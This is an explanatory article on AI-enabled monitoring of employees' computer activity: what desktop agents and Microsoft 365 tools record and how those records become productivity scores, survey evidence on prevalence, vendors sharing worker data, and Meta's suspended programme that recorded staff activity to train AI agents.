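# AI-enabled monitoring of employees' computer activity: what it records, what the signals show, how it affects workers and what the law allows

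## What employee activity monitoring is

Employee activity monitoring is the automatic recording of what a worker does on a computer or in workplace software, for the employer's use. Depending on the product and its settings, the software records which applications and websites a person opens, keystrokes and mouse movements, screenshots, and email, chat and meeting activity. It turns these records into figures such as active hours or a productivity score, which managers may use when they appraise, pay, discipline or dismiss people. Journalists and campaigners often call such products "bossware".

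Researchers usually study the practice as part of a wider category, electronic performance monitoring, which covers any use of technology to observe, record and analyse job-related behaviour. Kalischko and Riedl (2021), in *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace*, trace the term to a 1987 definition of "electronic work monitoring" as the "computerized collection, storage, analysis, and reporting of information about employees' productive activities". That definition covers warehouse scanners as well as keystroke loggers, so much of the research concerns jobs very different from desk work.

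The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), a brief from the European Commission's in-house research service, distinguishes three types of monitoring. Physical monitoring tracks workers' location with cameras, sensors and vehicle GPS. Time monitoring records the hours they work and when they enter and leave the building. Activity monitoring, typical of offices, covers computer use, calls and email, internet use and social media profiles. In a later working paper for the Centre, Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) found that physical tracking is associated with clearly worse working conditions, while the associations for activity monitoring are modest or neutral. Findings about the physical tracking of van drivers, for example, therefore cannot be assumed to apply to accountants whose computer use is monitored.

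### From a keystroke to a decision

The raw material is an event log, a time-stamped list of actions. Here is an invented one, for a lawyer with a contract to check:

- 10:02:11: word processor comes to the front, window title "Draft contract"
- 10:02:40: key pressed
- 10:16:05: mail program comes to the front
- 10:17:30: word processor comes to the front, window title "Draft contract"

Most of these lines concern the foreground window, the one that currently receives keyboard input. Most software conventionally treats this window as what the worker is doing, which can be wrong even in ordinary use. Someone with two screens may type notes in one window while reading a report in another, and the log will count all the time as spent on the notes.

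Logs also differ in whether they hold metadata, which is data about a communication such as its sender, time and length, or content, which is the message itself. An employer that keeps only metadata can see that the lawyer wrote to a client at 10:16 but cannot read the email. The two can overlap, because a window title is often a document name or subject line, and a title such as "Draft contract" reveals something about the content.

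Software derives signals from the log. The contract stayed in the foreground for 13 minutes and 54 seconds, which is its dwell time. The lawyer changed applications twice (two app switches) and came back to the contract once (a revisit). No key or mouse input arrived for more than 13 minutes, so a program with a five-minute threshold will record most of that time as idle. The software then turns the signals into a score, which might be the share of the day that counts as active or a sum that gives some applications more weight than others. A manager sees that the lawyer scored 61 and a colleague 78, and may act on the difference.

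Each step from capture to signal to score to decision relies on an assumption that the previous step cannot confirm. The lawyer in the example was working, reading a contract closely, but the log would contain the same four lines if the lawyer had opened the contract, pressed a key and left the room until 10:16.

### What AI adds

None of the calculations above require AI. A product that counts minutes per application and draws a bar chart is still a monitoring tool. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, says that the broader class of "algorithmic management" tools (software that automates or supports managers' tasks) varies in sophistication and that many of these tools contain no AI.

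Monitoring software uses AI for several tasks. A model can classify a website, document or screenshot as work or non-work, or assign it to a project, where an administrator once had to maintain a list by hand. Software can also learn a person's or team's usual pattern and mark departures from it. ConsumerAffairs' *Your boss may be watching* (2026) describes programs that use AI to flag behaviour considered unusual. Some employers also try to predict what workers will do. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, told the Associated Press that AI and data science let employers build "dossiers" that they can use to punish workers or to try to predict their behaviour, according to ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know* (2026). Language models can write summaries, so that a manager receives a paragraph about someone's week instead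 of a chart.

No supervisor has time to read thousands of log lines per employee per day, which for a long time limited how much anyone used the logs. Software that analyzes the logs and reports a conclusion removes that limit. However, a label such as "distracted" doesn't show the manager which events produced it.

### How the practice developed

Call centres had monitored performance for decades before researchers had a name for the practice. The early literature, from the 1980s, dealt mostly with call centres and with clerical work at computer terminals, where output could be counted in units such as calls. Kalischko and Riedl report that by the early 1990s writers were warning of the "Taylorization of the office", after Frederick W. Taylor, the American engineer known for his concept of industrial efficiency. Academic interest then faded for some years. Meanwhile, the technology progressed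 from recording keyboard activity, application use and mouse clicks to tracking email and web browsing, then to cheap sensors, and then to algorithms that sort people into profiles and help with decisions about hiring, promotion and dismissal.

The pandemic renewed interest in employee monitoring. In the spring of 2020, as many as half of the US workers who still had jobs were suddenly working from home, and managers turned to constant check-ins, always-on webcams and software that tracks keystrokes or mouse movement, according to Equitable Growth (2021), a US research organisation. Managers could no longer use presence at a desk as a rough sign that someone was working. The same year, Microsoft drew criticism for a "productivity score" in its office software that let managers see individual employees' activity, and it scaled the feature back.

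The consultancy Gartner estimated that the share of large businesses using electronic monitoring had doubled since the start of the pandemic, to about 60%. Equitable Growth's *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (2024) cites that figure but warns that much private-sector research of this kind does not disclose its methods. There is little doubt that monitoring has become more common, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

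### Why employers monitor, and what critics object to

Employers often cite productivity as a reason for monitoring workers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed the 217 comments the White House received after a 2023 request for public input on digital surveillance at work. GAO's *Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2024) lists productivity, performance, safety and health, and security as frequent purposes. GAO notes elsewhere that some employers began monitoring when they allowed remote work because they worried that people at home were slacking off. Others say they want to find out where workers need coaching or training.

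Employers also monitor activity for security, legal compliance and billing. A log showing that an account copied client files at midnight can reveal a theft or a stolen password, and investigators can use it to reconstruct what happened. Legal compliance matters most in regulated trades such as finance, where firms may have to retain staff communications and search them for misconduct. Lawyers, agencies and freelancers who charge by the hour can use an activity record to support their invoices.

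These purposes call for different data. Billing requires hours per client and security requires records of unusual events, but neither requires a ranking of staff by effort. Problems arise when an employer installs a tool for one purpose and then uses it for another. Seven of the 11 organisations interviewed for GAO's *Digital Surveillance*, a follow-up report from September 2025, raised this kind of misuse. Trade association representatives said that most of the tools were designed for safety and security and could do a poor job of measuring productivity. Some employers have no definite purpose. Cornelius König, a psychologist at Saarland University, says in Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* that many companies collect the data because they have the technology, and end up with terabytes they don't know how to use.

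Workers are divided about what monitoring is for. In Equitable Growth's survey, 42% agreed that their organisation used monitoring technology to protect health and safety, 36% to help people improve, 31% to discipline workers and 18% to discourage talk about problems at work.

Privacy was the most common concern in the comments GAO reviewed. A recorder on a work laptop can capture a message to a doctor as well as a client's email, and it extends monitoring into the home when employees work there. The records may also reach companies the employer didn't intend to share them with. University researchers logged 121 instances of nine monitoring platforms sending worker data to outside companies, including Meta, according to Fortune's *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (2026).

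One objection to minute-by-minute monitoring is that it violates workers' dignity by treating adults as people who will not work unless watched. This objection applies even if the data is never leaked or misread. Lannie Duong, a pharmacist whose clinic tracked the length of calls and appointments, told the Associated Press of feeling "not trusted, not appreciated, almost completely hopeless", ABC News reports.

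Another objection is that monitoring can mismeasure work. Research, reading, thinking and helping a colleague can all leave few traces on a computer, so people who do a lot of them may look unproductive. All 11 organisations that GAO interviewed said employers could misinterpret productivity data, and eight said employers could misuse it by making employment decisions without human review. Seven also said benchmarks may not represent the whole workforce, for instance because they were based on a sample with too few older or disabled workers. This is the easiest of the three objections to test, and it matters even to employers who don't care about privacy or dignity, because inaccurate measures lead them to make bad decisions.

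### How common it is

Published estimates of how common monitoring is range from about one in ten workers to nine in ten firms. Most of the difference comes from who was surveyed and what counted as monitoring.

The best European figures come from AIM-WORK, a survey of 70,316 people in all EU member states that the Joint Research Centre ran in 2024 and 2025 with the Commission's employment department. Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace* reports that the most common forms of monitoring were automatic recording of working hours (37% of workers) and entry cards (36%). Activity monitoring was much rarer, with 14% of workers reporting monitoring of their internet use, 12% of their calls or emails, and 11% of their keystrokes, screen or document use. That last share ranged from 4% in Hungary to 20% in Malta and Luxembourg. The rates among desk workers must be higher, because these figures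 cover workers in all jobs. The Centre found activity monitoring concentrated in finance, public administration, information technology and professional services. About 9% of workers faced both activity monitoring and automated evaluation, the combination closest to the scoring systems that most worry critics.

Eurofound, a separate EU agency, asked a looser question and got a slightly higher figure. In the 2024 working conditions survey behind its report *A new world of work*, 17% of workers said a computer program monitors their performance to some or a large extent.

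American workers report more monitoring. Pew Research Center (2024), a nonpartisan polling organisation, surveyed 5,273 US workers in October 2024. Among those not self-employed, 44% said their employer monitors messages on work email or chat, 43% how quickly they complete tasks, and 35% how they use their work computer, such as time in apps or websites visited. Most (69%) thought their employer monitored them about the right amount, while 12% thought it monitored them too closely. In the Equitable Growth survey, which the polling firm YouGov ran with 1,273 respondents in July 2024, 68% reported at least one form of electronic monitoring, 52% reported monitoring of a work device, and 37% reported monitoring of productivity (Equitable Growth, 2026). The device question covered phones and tablets as well as computers, which may partly explain why the 52% is higher than Pew's 35%.

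All of these figures are based on what workers know or believe. Some workers don't know they are being monitored, and others assume software is running when it isn't. In the AIM-WORK survey, only about half of respondents said their employer had explicitly told them about its monitoring practices.

Surveying managers avoids part of that problem, but the share of firms using monitoring tools doesn't measure how many workers are monitored or how closely. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries and published the results in 2025. In the US, 90% of firms had adopted at least one monitoring tool, compared with an average of 67% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 32% in Japan. But a tool that only records working time or the completion of tasks is enough to count, and a firm counts even if the tool covers only a few of its staff. The OECD attributes its high overall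 adoption rates to its broad definition. Figures for specific kinds of monitoring are more informative. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a summary by the trade unions' advisory body to the OECD, reports that 55% of US firms monitor workers' conversations.

Figures from vendors need more care. In ADP Research's *People at Work 2025* (2025), a survey of nearly 38,000 workers in 34 markets, nearly a third said that their employer constantly watched them. ADP sells payroll and personnel software, and the question measures whether workers feel watched, which can result from a supervisor in the room as well as from software. Remote staff felt hardly more watched than people who worked on site every day, which surprised ADP Research.

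Other figures in circulation have weaker support. The often-repeated claim that 74% of US employers use online monitoring comes from a 2025 survey by ExpressVPN, which sells privacy software. It appears on pages such as *74% of US employers use online monitoring, survey finds*, published by Jibble, which makes time-tracking software. The same survey also produced the claim that 61% of employers use AI to assess productivity. ITPro's *Workplace monitoring is still out of control* cites an estimate from Software Finder, a firm that helps businesses choose software, that an activity tracker monitors one worker in five. This is close to what the independent surveys suggest for some groups of workers. None of the large independent surveys gives a direct figure for the share of employers that apply AI to activity records rather than just keep them.

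## What is recorded on the work computer and where the records go

Desktop monitoring usually uses a small background program on the work computer, which vendors call an agent. IT staff can install it over the network, as they do updates, and it may show the worker an icon with a timer or run invisibly. Some employers use a browser extension alongside the agent or instead of it. An extension records only activity inside the browser, but that covers most of the day for someone who works almost entirely in web applications.

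The monitoring program takes most of its data from the operating system, which has to track the front window and the latest key press anyway. *TrustmeWatcher* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple setup in which ActivityWatch, an open-source tracker, logged application use and keyboard and mouse activity for 17 people doing computer-based work in their usual settings. ActivityWatch's background processes store the log on the worker's own machine.

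Commercial products generally send their logs to the vendor's servers, where managers can open them in a dashboard. Munn (2024), in *More Than Monitoring*, notes that employers increasingly rent monitoring as a cloud service, so workers may be unable to change its settings and may not know it is running. Munn also summarises Fabricio Barili's research on two well-known products. Time Doctor records software and mouse use and intervenes when activity seems to drop. Teramind combines screenshots, audio recording, mouse tracking and time logging, and Barili describes its guiding aim as the "search for violations".

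### Windows, titles and web addresses

The basic record is the foreground-window event, which the program writes each time a different window comes to the front. The program counts no time for windows in the background. If someone takes notes in a word processor while listening to a video call, the record will show the word processor but not the call. Someone who controls a second computer through a remote-desktop window may appear to spend all day in a single application, unless the second computer also has monitoring software.

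Recording window titles changes an entry such as "word processor, 12 minutes" to "word processor, Draft contract, 12 minutes", which is enough detail to bill the time to a client. Titles can also expose private details, such as a patient's name in a file name. But a title usually stays the same throughout a document, so it doesn't show how far someone read, and a file that its author never renamed may appear only as "Document1".

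Many products record the web address of the active tab, because the browser's name alone doesn't show whether someone is on the tax authority's website or checking football scores. A full address often includes the words someone typed into a search box, so it can be very revealing. Some employers keep only the domain, the part of the address that identifies the site. This protects the worker better but loses useful distinctions, because a programming tutorial and a music video can both appear as youtube.com. Even the full address doesn't show why the person visited the page or whether they read it.

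### Keys, mouse and idle time

Keystroke monitoring software can count keystrokes or log which keys were pressed. A count shows, for example, that someone pressed 212 keys between 09:00 and 09:08. An investigator can use a log of the keys themselves to reconstruct an email, including sentences the writer deleted before sending it. Such a log can also capture passwords and private messages. The choice between counting and logging probably matters more for privacy than any other keyboard or mouse monitoring setting.

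Neither kind of record is a good measure of how much work someone has done. A high keystroke count could come from writing a report or from a long argument in a personal chat. Text that a worker pastes, dictates or generates with an AI tool adds very few keystrokes. An analyst who thinks for 20 minutes and then corrects a formula may press only six keys.

Mouse records cover movement, clicks and scrolling. They help distinguish a worker who is reading from one who is away, because someone reading a long document scrolls regularly. On a large screen, though, a reader can spend several minutes on a page without touching anything. Mouse input is also easy to fake, because cheap devices called mouse jigglers can move the pointer while a worker is away.

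Idle detection uses both kinds of input. The employer or vendor sets how long a gap must last to count as idle, and changing that threshold can change a worker's productivity score even if their work stays the same. Phone calls, work on paper, thinking, and work on an unmonitored second device, such as a tablet, all produce the same gap as an absence. Some products reduce this error by counting video calls as activity, or by showing a prompt where returning workers can say what they were doing.

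### Screenshots

A screenshot captures whatever is visible at one moment. The program may take one at fixed or random intervals, or when a rule triggers it, such as when the employee opens a particular website. Screenshots can correct some of the errors described above. For example, a screenshot of both monitors will show the report someone is reading on one screen while they type notes on the other. Screenshots also capture a lot that the employer has no use for, such as a bank balance, a medical appointment or a message from a colleague who never agreed to be recorded.

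What happens between two screenshots leaves no picture. Nor does a screenshot reveal whether anyone was looking at the screen.

Recording more data doesn't fully solve these problems. Yu and colleagues added a camera, an eye tracker and audio to their activity logs, but still gave participants repeated questionnaires because the logs don't record whether a person felt focused, tired or productive. They note that their computer records omit meetings and off-screen work, and that an application's category can't show what someone intended to do with it. Munn writes that the "extra" tasks that keep a business running also go uncounted.

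### Half an hour in a log

The following invented log covers half an hour in the morning of an analyst who is preparing a budget.

| Time | Foreground window | Keyboard or mouse input |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00–09:08 | Spreadsheet | Yes |
| 09:08–09:09 | Chat | Yes |
| 09:09–09:15 | Spreadsheet | Yes |
| 09:15–09:27 | PDF report | Until 09:17, then none |
| 09:27–09:28 | Chat | Yes |
| 09:28–09:30 | Spreadsheet | Yes |

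The totals are 16 minutes in the spreadsheet, 12 in the report and two in chat. A window title would add the name of the report. Recorded keystrokes would show whether the message at 09:08 was a question about the March figures or an arrangement for lunch. Screenshots taken every ten minutes, at 09:04, 09:14 and 09:24, would show the spreadsheet twice and the report once, but not the chat.

The ten minutes from 09:17 are the hardest to interpret. The analyst may have read the report closely, copied figures from it onto paper, taken a client's call on a mobile phone or gone to make coffee. The screenshot at 09:24 could look the same in all four cases. A webcam might show that the analyst hadn't gone for coffee, but it couldn't distinguish careful reading from daydreaming.

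### Where monitoring companies send data

Vendors of monitoring software may share workers' details with parties other than the employer. *Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data* (2026), an investigation by researchers at Vanderbilt University, Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, covers nine widely used platforms, including Hubstaff, Deputy and Time Doctor 2. According to Fortune, the researchers signed up as an employer, set up each platform, then logged in as a worker and captured the data the apps sent out. This method doesn't rely on vendors' accounts of what they share, but it can't show what the recipients did with the data or what the vendors' servers later passed on.

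All nine platforms sent identifying details, such as names, email addresses and the name of the employer, to outside companies within a single session. The researchers counted 121 instances. Recipients included Facebook, Google, Microsoft and AppLovin, a mobile advertising company. Workers who used a platform through a web browser were more exposed than those who used its phone app, with 104 instances against 39. (These add up to more than 121 because some companies received data by both routes.)

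According to the investigation's footnotes, 76 of the 121 instances came from managers' accounts and 45 from other workers' accounts. Some recipients look like ordinary suppliers. Intercom, for example, provides customer-service software, and a vendor that uses it for a help desk has to send it some information about the people who ask for help. It is harder to see why a time tracker would need to send a worker's email address to Facebook or to ZoomInfo, which supplies business data to sales teams.

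The platforms also sent information about workers' online activity to 145 third-party domains, with each platform contacting between 14 and 54. This information included IP addresses (numbers that identify a device's internet connection), device details, web pages visited and unique identifiers. The domains must belong to fewer than 145 companies, because Google owns both google.com and googletagmanager.com, and Microsoft owns both linkedin.com and bing.com. The list also includes the payments company Stripe and the Russian search company Yandex. Fortune's claim that monitoring programs shared names and email addresses with "hundreds" of data brokers and technology companies goes beyond these figures.

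The researchers observed platforms sharing account details and the kind of technical data that web trackers commonly collect. They did not report that any platform passed screenshots, typed text or productivity scores to an advertiser. The sharing they observed is a privacy problem, but a much smaller one than exporting activity logs wholesale would be.

The phone apps of three of the nine platforms can collect a worker's precise location at any time, even when running in the background and potentially after the worker has clocked out. Three can require access to the phone's motion sensors before the worker can clock in. Fortune reported that these three "required" such access, which is a stronger claim than the researchers made. For desk workers, these features matter mainly if the employer makes them clock in by phone.

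Only two of the nine vendors named specific outside recipients of employees' details in their privacy policies or terms of service, and the testers found recipients that even those two had left out. An employer therefore can't rely on a vendor's published list to learn where its staff's details go.

The researchers also describe risks from what recipients could do with the data, though they did not observe any company doing these things with the data from the test. Data brokers sell services that match an email address to a home address and phone number, so a recipient could build a detailed profile of a worker without that person's knowledge. Recipients could also use records of when and where someone uses the app to guess how committed that person is to the job, and they may sell the data on. These risks are plausible because the matching services exist and email addresses are good identifiers,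 but the test did not measure how often such profiling happens.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

Employers use activity records to judge workers' performance. In 2026, Meta began collecting similar records to train AI models to use computers.

In April, Meta told staff about the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) in an internal memo. The software would run on US employees' computers, on a list of work-related apps and websites, and record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional snapshots of the screen, according to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). Meta wanted the recordings to help build AI agents, software that carries out tasks on its own, because its models had trouble with routine actions such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. Andrew Bosworth, the company's chief technology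 officer, described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them.

Other AI developers were looking for similar material. OpenAI reportedly asked outside contractors to upload real work from previous jobs, such as presentations and spreadsheets, according to *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026).

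A vendor can compute a productivity score from application times and key counts without any content, but the score must be linked to a named employee. Training an AI agent from examples requires a record of what was on the screen and the order in which someone acted on it, though that person's identity is largely irrelevant. An AI training programme can therefore record far more than many monitoring products do without scoring anybody. Doubts about whether idle time measures effort don't apply to such a programme, but the privacy objections do, and they may be stronger because it collects so much content.

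Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said from the start that the company would use the data only to train models, not to assess performance, and that safeguards would protect "sensitive content". Stone did not specify which data the safeguards would exclude, according to Reuters. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes some of the answers employees received when they pressed for details on internal forums. Bosworth confirmed that the tool could record activity in Gmail, advised people with concerns not to check personal email at work, and said there was no way to opt out on a company laptop. In the same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off 10% of its workforce, about 8,000 people, and some employees feared that they were helping to train their own replacements.

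Paul and Sterling reported for Reuters on 29 May that MCI was collecting data from more than 200 apps and websites, a number Meta confirmed was roughly right. According to a question-and-answer document for staff, the tool would capture emails and direct messages sent to US employees, wherever the sender was. So although Meta had not installed MCI on European laptops, messages from European colleagues could still end up in the training data, which raised questions under EU data protection law.

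According to the same document, Meta would "dissociate" the data from identifying information about the employee and could not look up or delete one person's records. If so, the assurance about performance reviews is more credible, because a manager could not easily retrieve a particular subordinate's records. But removing the account name still leaves any names that appear in chats or emails.

One employee used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to analyse MCI's log files, and others at Meta replicated the analysis. It indicated that Meta had attached MCI to its existing data security software, so that the tool also gathered code changes, web addresses, clipboard contents and the times when the computer slept and woke, and that it stored this data unencrypted. The employee wrote in a post that such data could produce "a complete behavioral model of how a knowledge worker does their job". Dave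 Arnold, a Meta spokesperson, called the post's conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but would not answer questions about its specific claims, Paul and Sterling report.

By then opposition was well organised. In May more than 1,600 employees signed a petition, warning of "breaches and unauthorized disclosure", according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. Staff also handed out flyers at several US sites, and some found ways to disable the program in their device settings, according to heise online's *After protests*. Employees complained too because the software drained laptop batteries and in some cases used up a month's home internet allowance within days. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the project at a company meeting, saying that "AI models learn from watching really smart people do things" and that Meta's staff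 were on average more intelligent than the contractors it could hire instead.

On 2 June, Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in Meta's AI division, told staff in a memo that they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and could ask for an exemption, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta Scales Back Employee Tracking Plan After Internal Backlash* (2026). The memo did not specify who would qualify for an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*. A pause helps employees who know they are about to open a medical record, but it is less useful when a private message arrives during recording.

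The breach that the petition had warned about came within three weeks. On 18 June someone at Meta discovered that employees could open MCI data they should not have had access to. Engineers issued a fix within four hours, but it failed to secure the data, according to Outlook Business' *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach*. On 22 June an engineer issued an internal security notice about employee data in 45,000 database tables that anyone at the company could open. Documents that WIRED viewed listed the contents as "full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, people and performance data". The tables reportedly also held tax and medical information, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta Pauses Employee Activity Tracking Program Over Data Security Concerns* (2026).

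The tables could have contained "performance data" even if Meta had kept its promise not to use MCI in appraisals. A manager who wrote a performance review on a recorded laptop would have put such data there. But the exposure still undermined the promise, because a rule about how a company will use data offers little protection if the whole workforce can open the data.

Meta suspended MCI the same day. The company said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data, and Bosworth conceded that the project had fallen short of the standards in its own privacy review. Quartz (2026) reports that some computers were still collecting data that afternoon. The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed 'where it wasn't supposed to go'* reports that Bosworth said in an interview filmed later in June that a researcher had moved sensitive data to a place where it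 did not belong, and that no outsider had broken in.

Kasriel said Meta would restart the tool only when it was confident in its data protection controls, and that it had already gathered enough data to assess the tool's long-term value. The petition passed 1,800 signatures. In mid-September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described the programme as suspended but not cancelled. Meta had indicated that participation would be optional if the programme returned, and had not said whether it had trained any models on the data.

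## What email, chat, calendar and meeting tools record

Microsoft 365, Google Workspace, Slack and Zoom keep records of people's work on the provider's servers, so an employer can get them without a desktop agent. The services need these records to run. A mail server needs the sender, recipients and time of a message, and a shared document keeps a history of edits so that colleagues can undo mistakes. The records cover use of a worker's account on a phone or home computer as well as the office laptop, but not work outside the suite, such as an hour in a specialist design program.

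Staff use many of these records themselves, such as mailboxes, calendars and version histories. Employers can also consult administrator audit logs and analytics products. The logs list actions by named account for security and legal investigations, and the analytics products turn activity into totals and comparisons. The same event can look quite different in staff's own records, the audit logs and the analytics.

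### Audit logs

Audit logging is on by default in Microsoft 365. The log has entries for sending messages, searching, and opening, editing or downloading files. Between November 2023 and May 2024, Microsoft began giving standard customers 30 kinds of entry previously reserved for premium customers, according to *Increased security visibility through new Standard Logs in Microsoft Purview Audit* (arishojaswi, 2024), a post by a Microsoft employee. One of these shows when each participant joined and left a Teams meeting. Standard logs are kept for 180 days and premium logs for one to ten years, according to an IT guide from Texas A&M, a US university.

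Google Workspace, Slack and Zoom give administrators similar records, though the detail depends on the plan. Zoom can report when each participant joined and left a call. Until April 2020 it also showed hosts which participants had switched to another window for more than 30 seconds during screen sharing.

Audit log entries don't always match what the user did. After someone opens a file, Microsoft's log doesn't record further openings by the same person for five minutes, so three visits in four minutes leave one entry. A phone synchronising a mail folder can create an entry for accessing mail, even when its owner isn't using it. Browsers sometimes fetch a page or preview in advance, which creates an entry for something the user may never have looked at. Microsoft warns that the difference between its "previewed" and "accessed" entries "isn't a guarantee of the user's intent". A manager who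 counts file openings as a sign of effort probably won't check other evidence to work around these quirks, as an investigator tracing a stolen password can.

### Presence and location status

Presence status is the marker beside a person's name that shows colleagues whether they are available, busy or away. Teams and Slack mark desktop users as away after several minutes without keyboard or mouse input. Teams also marks them as away when they lock the screen. It uses the calendar too, so a worker can appear busy during a scheduled meeting without joining it. Someone who runs Slack in a browser tab may appear away while typing in another program.

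"Away" therefore has the same weakness as idle time in a desktop log, and a mouse jiggler can prevent both. Workers can also set their status by hand. The status only has to be roughly right to help colleagues decide whether to call. But software with the right permissions can check it every minute and save the results, which an employer can then treat as an attendance record.

In 2025 Microsoft announced a Teams feature that automatically records which building a worker is in when their computer joins the office Wi-Fi. Microsoft said the feature would be off by default and that administrators would decide whether to enable it. The recorded location is better evidence of attendance than a presence marker because the computer can join that Wi-Fi only in the building. However, it doesn't show whether anyone is working on the computer.

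### How Viva Insights measures a day

Viva Insights is Microsoft's analytics product for email, calendar, chat and call data. Microsoft publishes definitions of its measures, but employers can change some of the rules. The table applies the definitions to an invented day in which an analyst works from 09:00 to 17:00, has a calendar meeting from 11:00 to 12:00, and reads or sends a message at 09:30, 10:10, 13:15 and 14:00. The totals treat each message as taking no time.

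| Measure | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting hours | Scheduled meetings with at least one other person | 1 h |
| Available-to-focus hours | Working hours minus meetings and scheduled Teams calls | 7 h |
| Uninterrupted hours | Blocks of at least an hour with no meetings, email, Teams calls, chats or channel activity | 4 h 15 min |
| Interrupted hours | The rest of the available-to-focus time | 2 h 45 min |

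The morning adds nothing to the uninterrupted total because the two messages leave no gap of an hour or more. If the 10:10 message had arrived at 09:40, the total would rise by 1 hour and 20 minutes. The three hours after 14:00 count in full, even if the analyst spent them at the dentist instead of working on the budget, and lunch counts too. The measure shows how long someone went without communicating through Microsoft's tools. Concentrated work requires such time, but the measure doesn't show whether the person spent it that way. In a company that uses Slack for chat, staff could appear uninterrupted all day even if they answered messages every five minutes.

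Microsoft takes meeting hours from the Outlook calendar, so it counts a scheduled meeting even if the worker never joins it in Teams. The audit log would contain no joining time for that meeting. "Adjusted" hours count overlapping time only once. Microsoft's *Glossary for advanced analysis* gives the example of invitations for 2:00 to 3:00 and 2:30 to 3:30, which yield 1.5 adjusted hours if the worker has declined neither. According to Microsoft's *Meeting habits in Viva Insights*, the summary that employees see of their own habits leaves out private, tentative and all-day meetings.

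After-hours collaboration is time spent outside working hours in meetings, email, chats, calls and channels with at least one other person. It includes the time of a parent who stops work at 15:00 and chooses to answer email from 20:00 to 21:00, unless their recorded working hours reflect that arrangement. Work done alone, such as writing a report until midnight, is not counted. The time spent on email is an estimate, because the tools record when a message was sent but not how long it took to write.

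Viva Insights also counts an email as urgent, or a calendar entry as learning, if the subject line contains certain keywords. It counts any meeting that a worker attends with both their manager and their manager's manager towards "redundant meeting hours", a name that implies a judgement even though the measure ignores how useful the meeting was.

### Who sees the figures

Microsoft says only employees can see their own personal insights. Managers get aggregated figures for their teams. According to Microsoft's *Configure manager settings*, the minimum team size is five, which administrators can raise but not lower. The count includes the manager, so a manager with four people below them can qualify. Organisation figures have a separate minimum group size, also at least five, and are hidden for weeks when fewer people than that were active in Outlook and Teams.

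A minimum group size can't stop someone from working out one person's hours by comparing a team's totals before and after that person leaves. Suppose six people average three hours of after-hours work a week, and the average falls to two when one of them leaves. The total drops from 18 hours to 10, so if the other five kept the same habits, the person who left worked eight. Microsoft says it protects manager views with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that one person's data barely changes the published result. This makes the subtraction much less reliable. But Microsoft's claim that individuals can "never be identified" is too strong, because differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a person without eliminating it.

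Analysts see more than managers do because they can obtain data with one row per person, though Microsoft removes the names. If the rows also include department and location, an analyst may recognise the only lawyer in a small office. Employees can opt out of having their behavioural data in these rows if the administrator has enabled that choice, according to Microsoft's *Customize Viva Insights privacy settings*. Employees who opt out remain in team totals and in queries about meetings.

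Many organisations may not have these measures switched on. Microsoft has disabled focus, meeting and network analytics by default for customers who joined after 15 October 2025, and for existing customers who weren't using them. An administrator can turn them on at any time.

### From Productivity Score to Adoption Score

In 2020, people objected strongly to Microsoft's Productivity Score because it showed figures for named employees. The tool, first released in 2019, combined data ranging from email use to network connections into an overall score for an organisation. By default, managers could also look up individuals who sent fewer emails, took less part in group chats or failed to collaborate in shared documents, according to a Guardian report quoted by 9to5Mac (2020). Microsoft had insisted at launch that the product was "not a work monitoring tool", pointing out that it aggregated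 user data over 28 days and let administrators anonymise it. But totalling a named person's data over 28 days doesn't hide whose data it is, and a manager may find that total more useful than a daily figure.

Wolfie Christl, a researcher who studies the use of personal data, led the criticism. The Independent's *Microsoft tool lets employers watch staff and award 'productivity scores'* quotes his complaint that "Microsoft gets the power to define highly arbitrary metrics" that could affect millions of employees.

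Microsoft (2020) responded on 1 December, about a week after the criticism spread. It removed user names from the product and reported communication, meetings, content collaboration, teamwork and mobility only for the whole organisation. It kept device identifiers in three technical measures so that IT staff could fix faults. Microsoft also said that the score "was never designed to score individual users". This was true of the overall score, which ran from 0 to 800 and described the organisation, but critics had objected mainly to the activity data shown with users' names.

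Named data remained available elsewhere in Microsoft 365. Separate usage reports list activity by user, and Microsoft began hiding the names by default only in September 2021. A global administrator, who has almost unlimited access to an organisation's settings, can reveal the names again. Microsoft records that change in the audit log, which the workers concerned would not normally see.

Adoption Score replaced Productivity Score in 2022. It awards up to 100 points in each of six categories, including AI adoption where the organisation has licences for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The maximum total fell from 900 to 600 in early 2026, when Microsoft dropped the technical measures. Administrators can compare departments or cities, but only for groups of at least 10 users, according to Microsoft. They can also send prompts to staff who attach files to emails instead of sharing links.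 The new name is more accurate, since the score measures use of Microsoft's features rather than output. Christl's objection about who chooses the metrics still applies, although the score no longer exposes named individuals.

### What contact networks reveal

Software can map an organisation's working relationships from metadata alone. It represents each person as a point and draws a line between two people who communicate, giving the line more weight the more often they do. Most network measures in Viva Insights count only two-way contact, which excludes newsletters and company-wide announcements.

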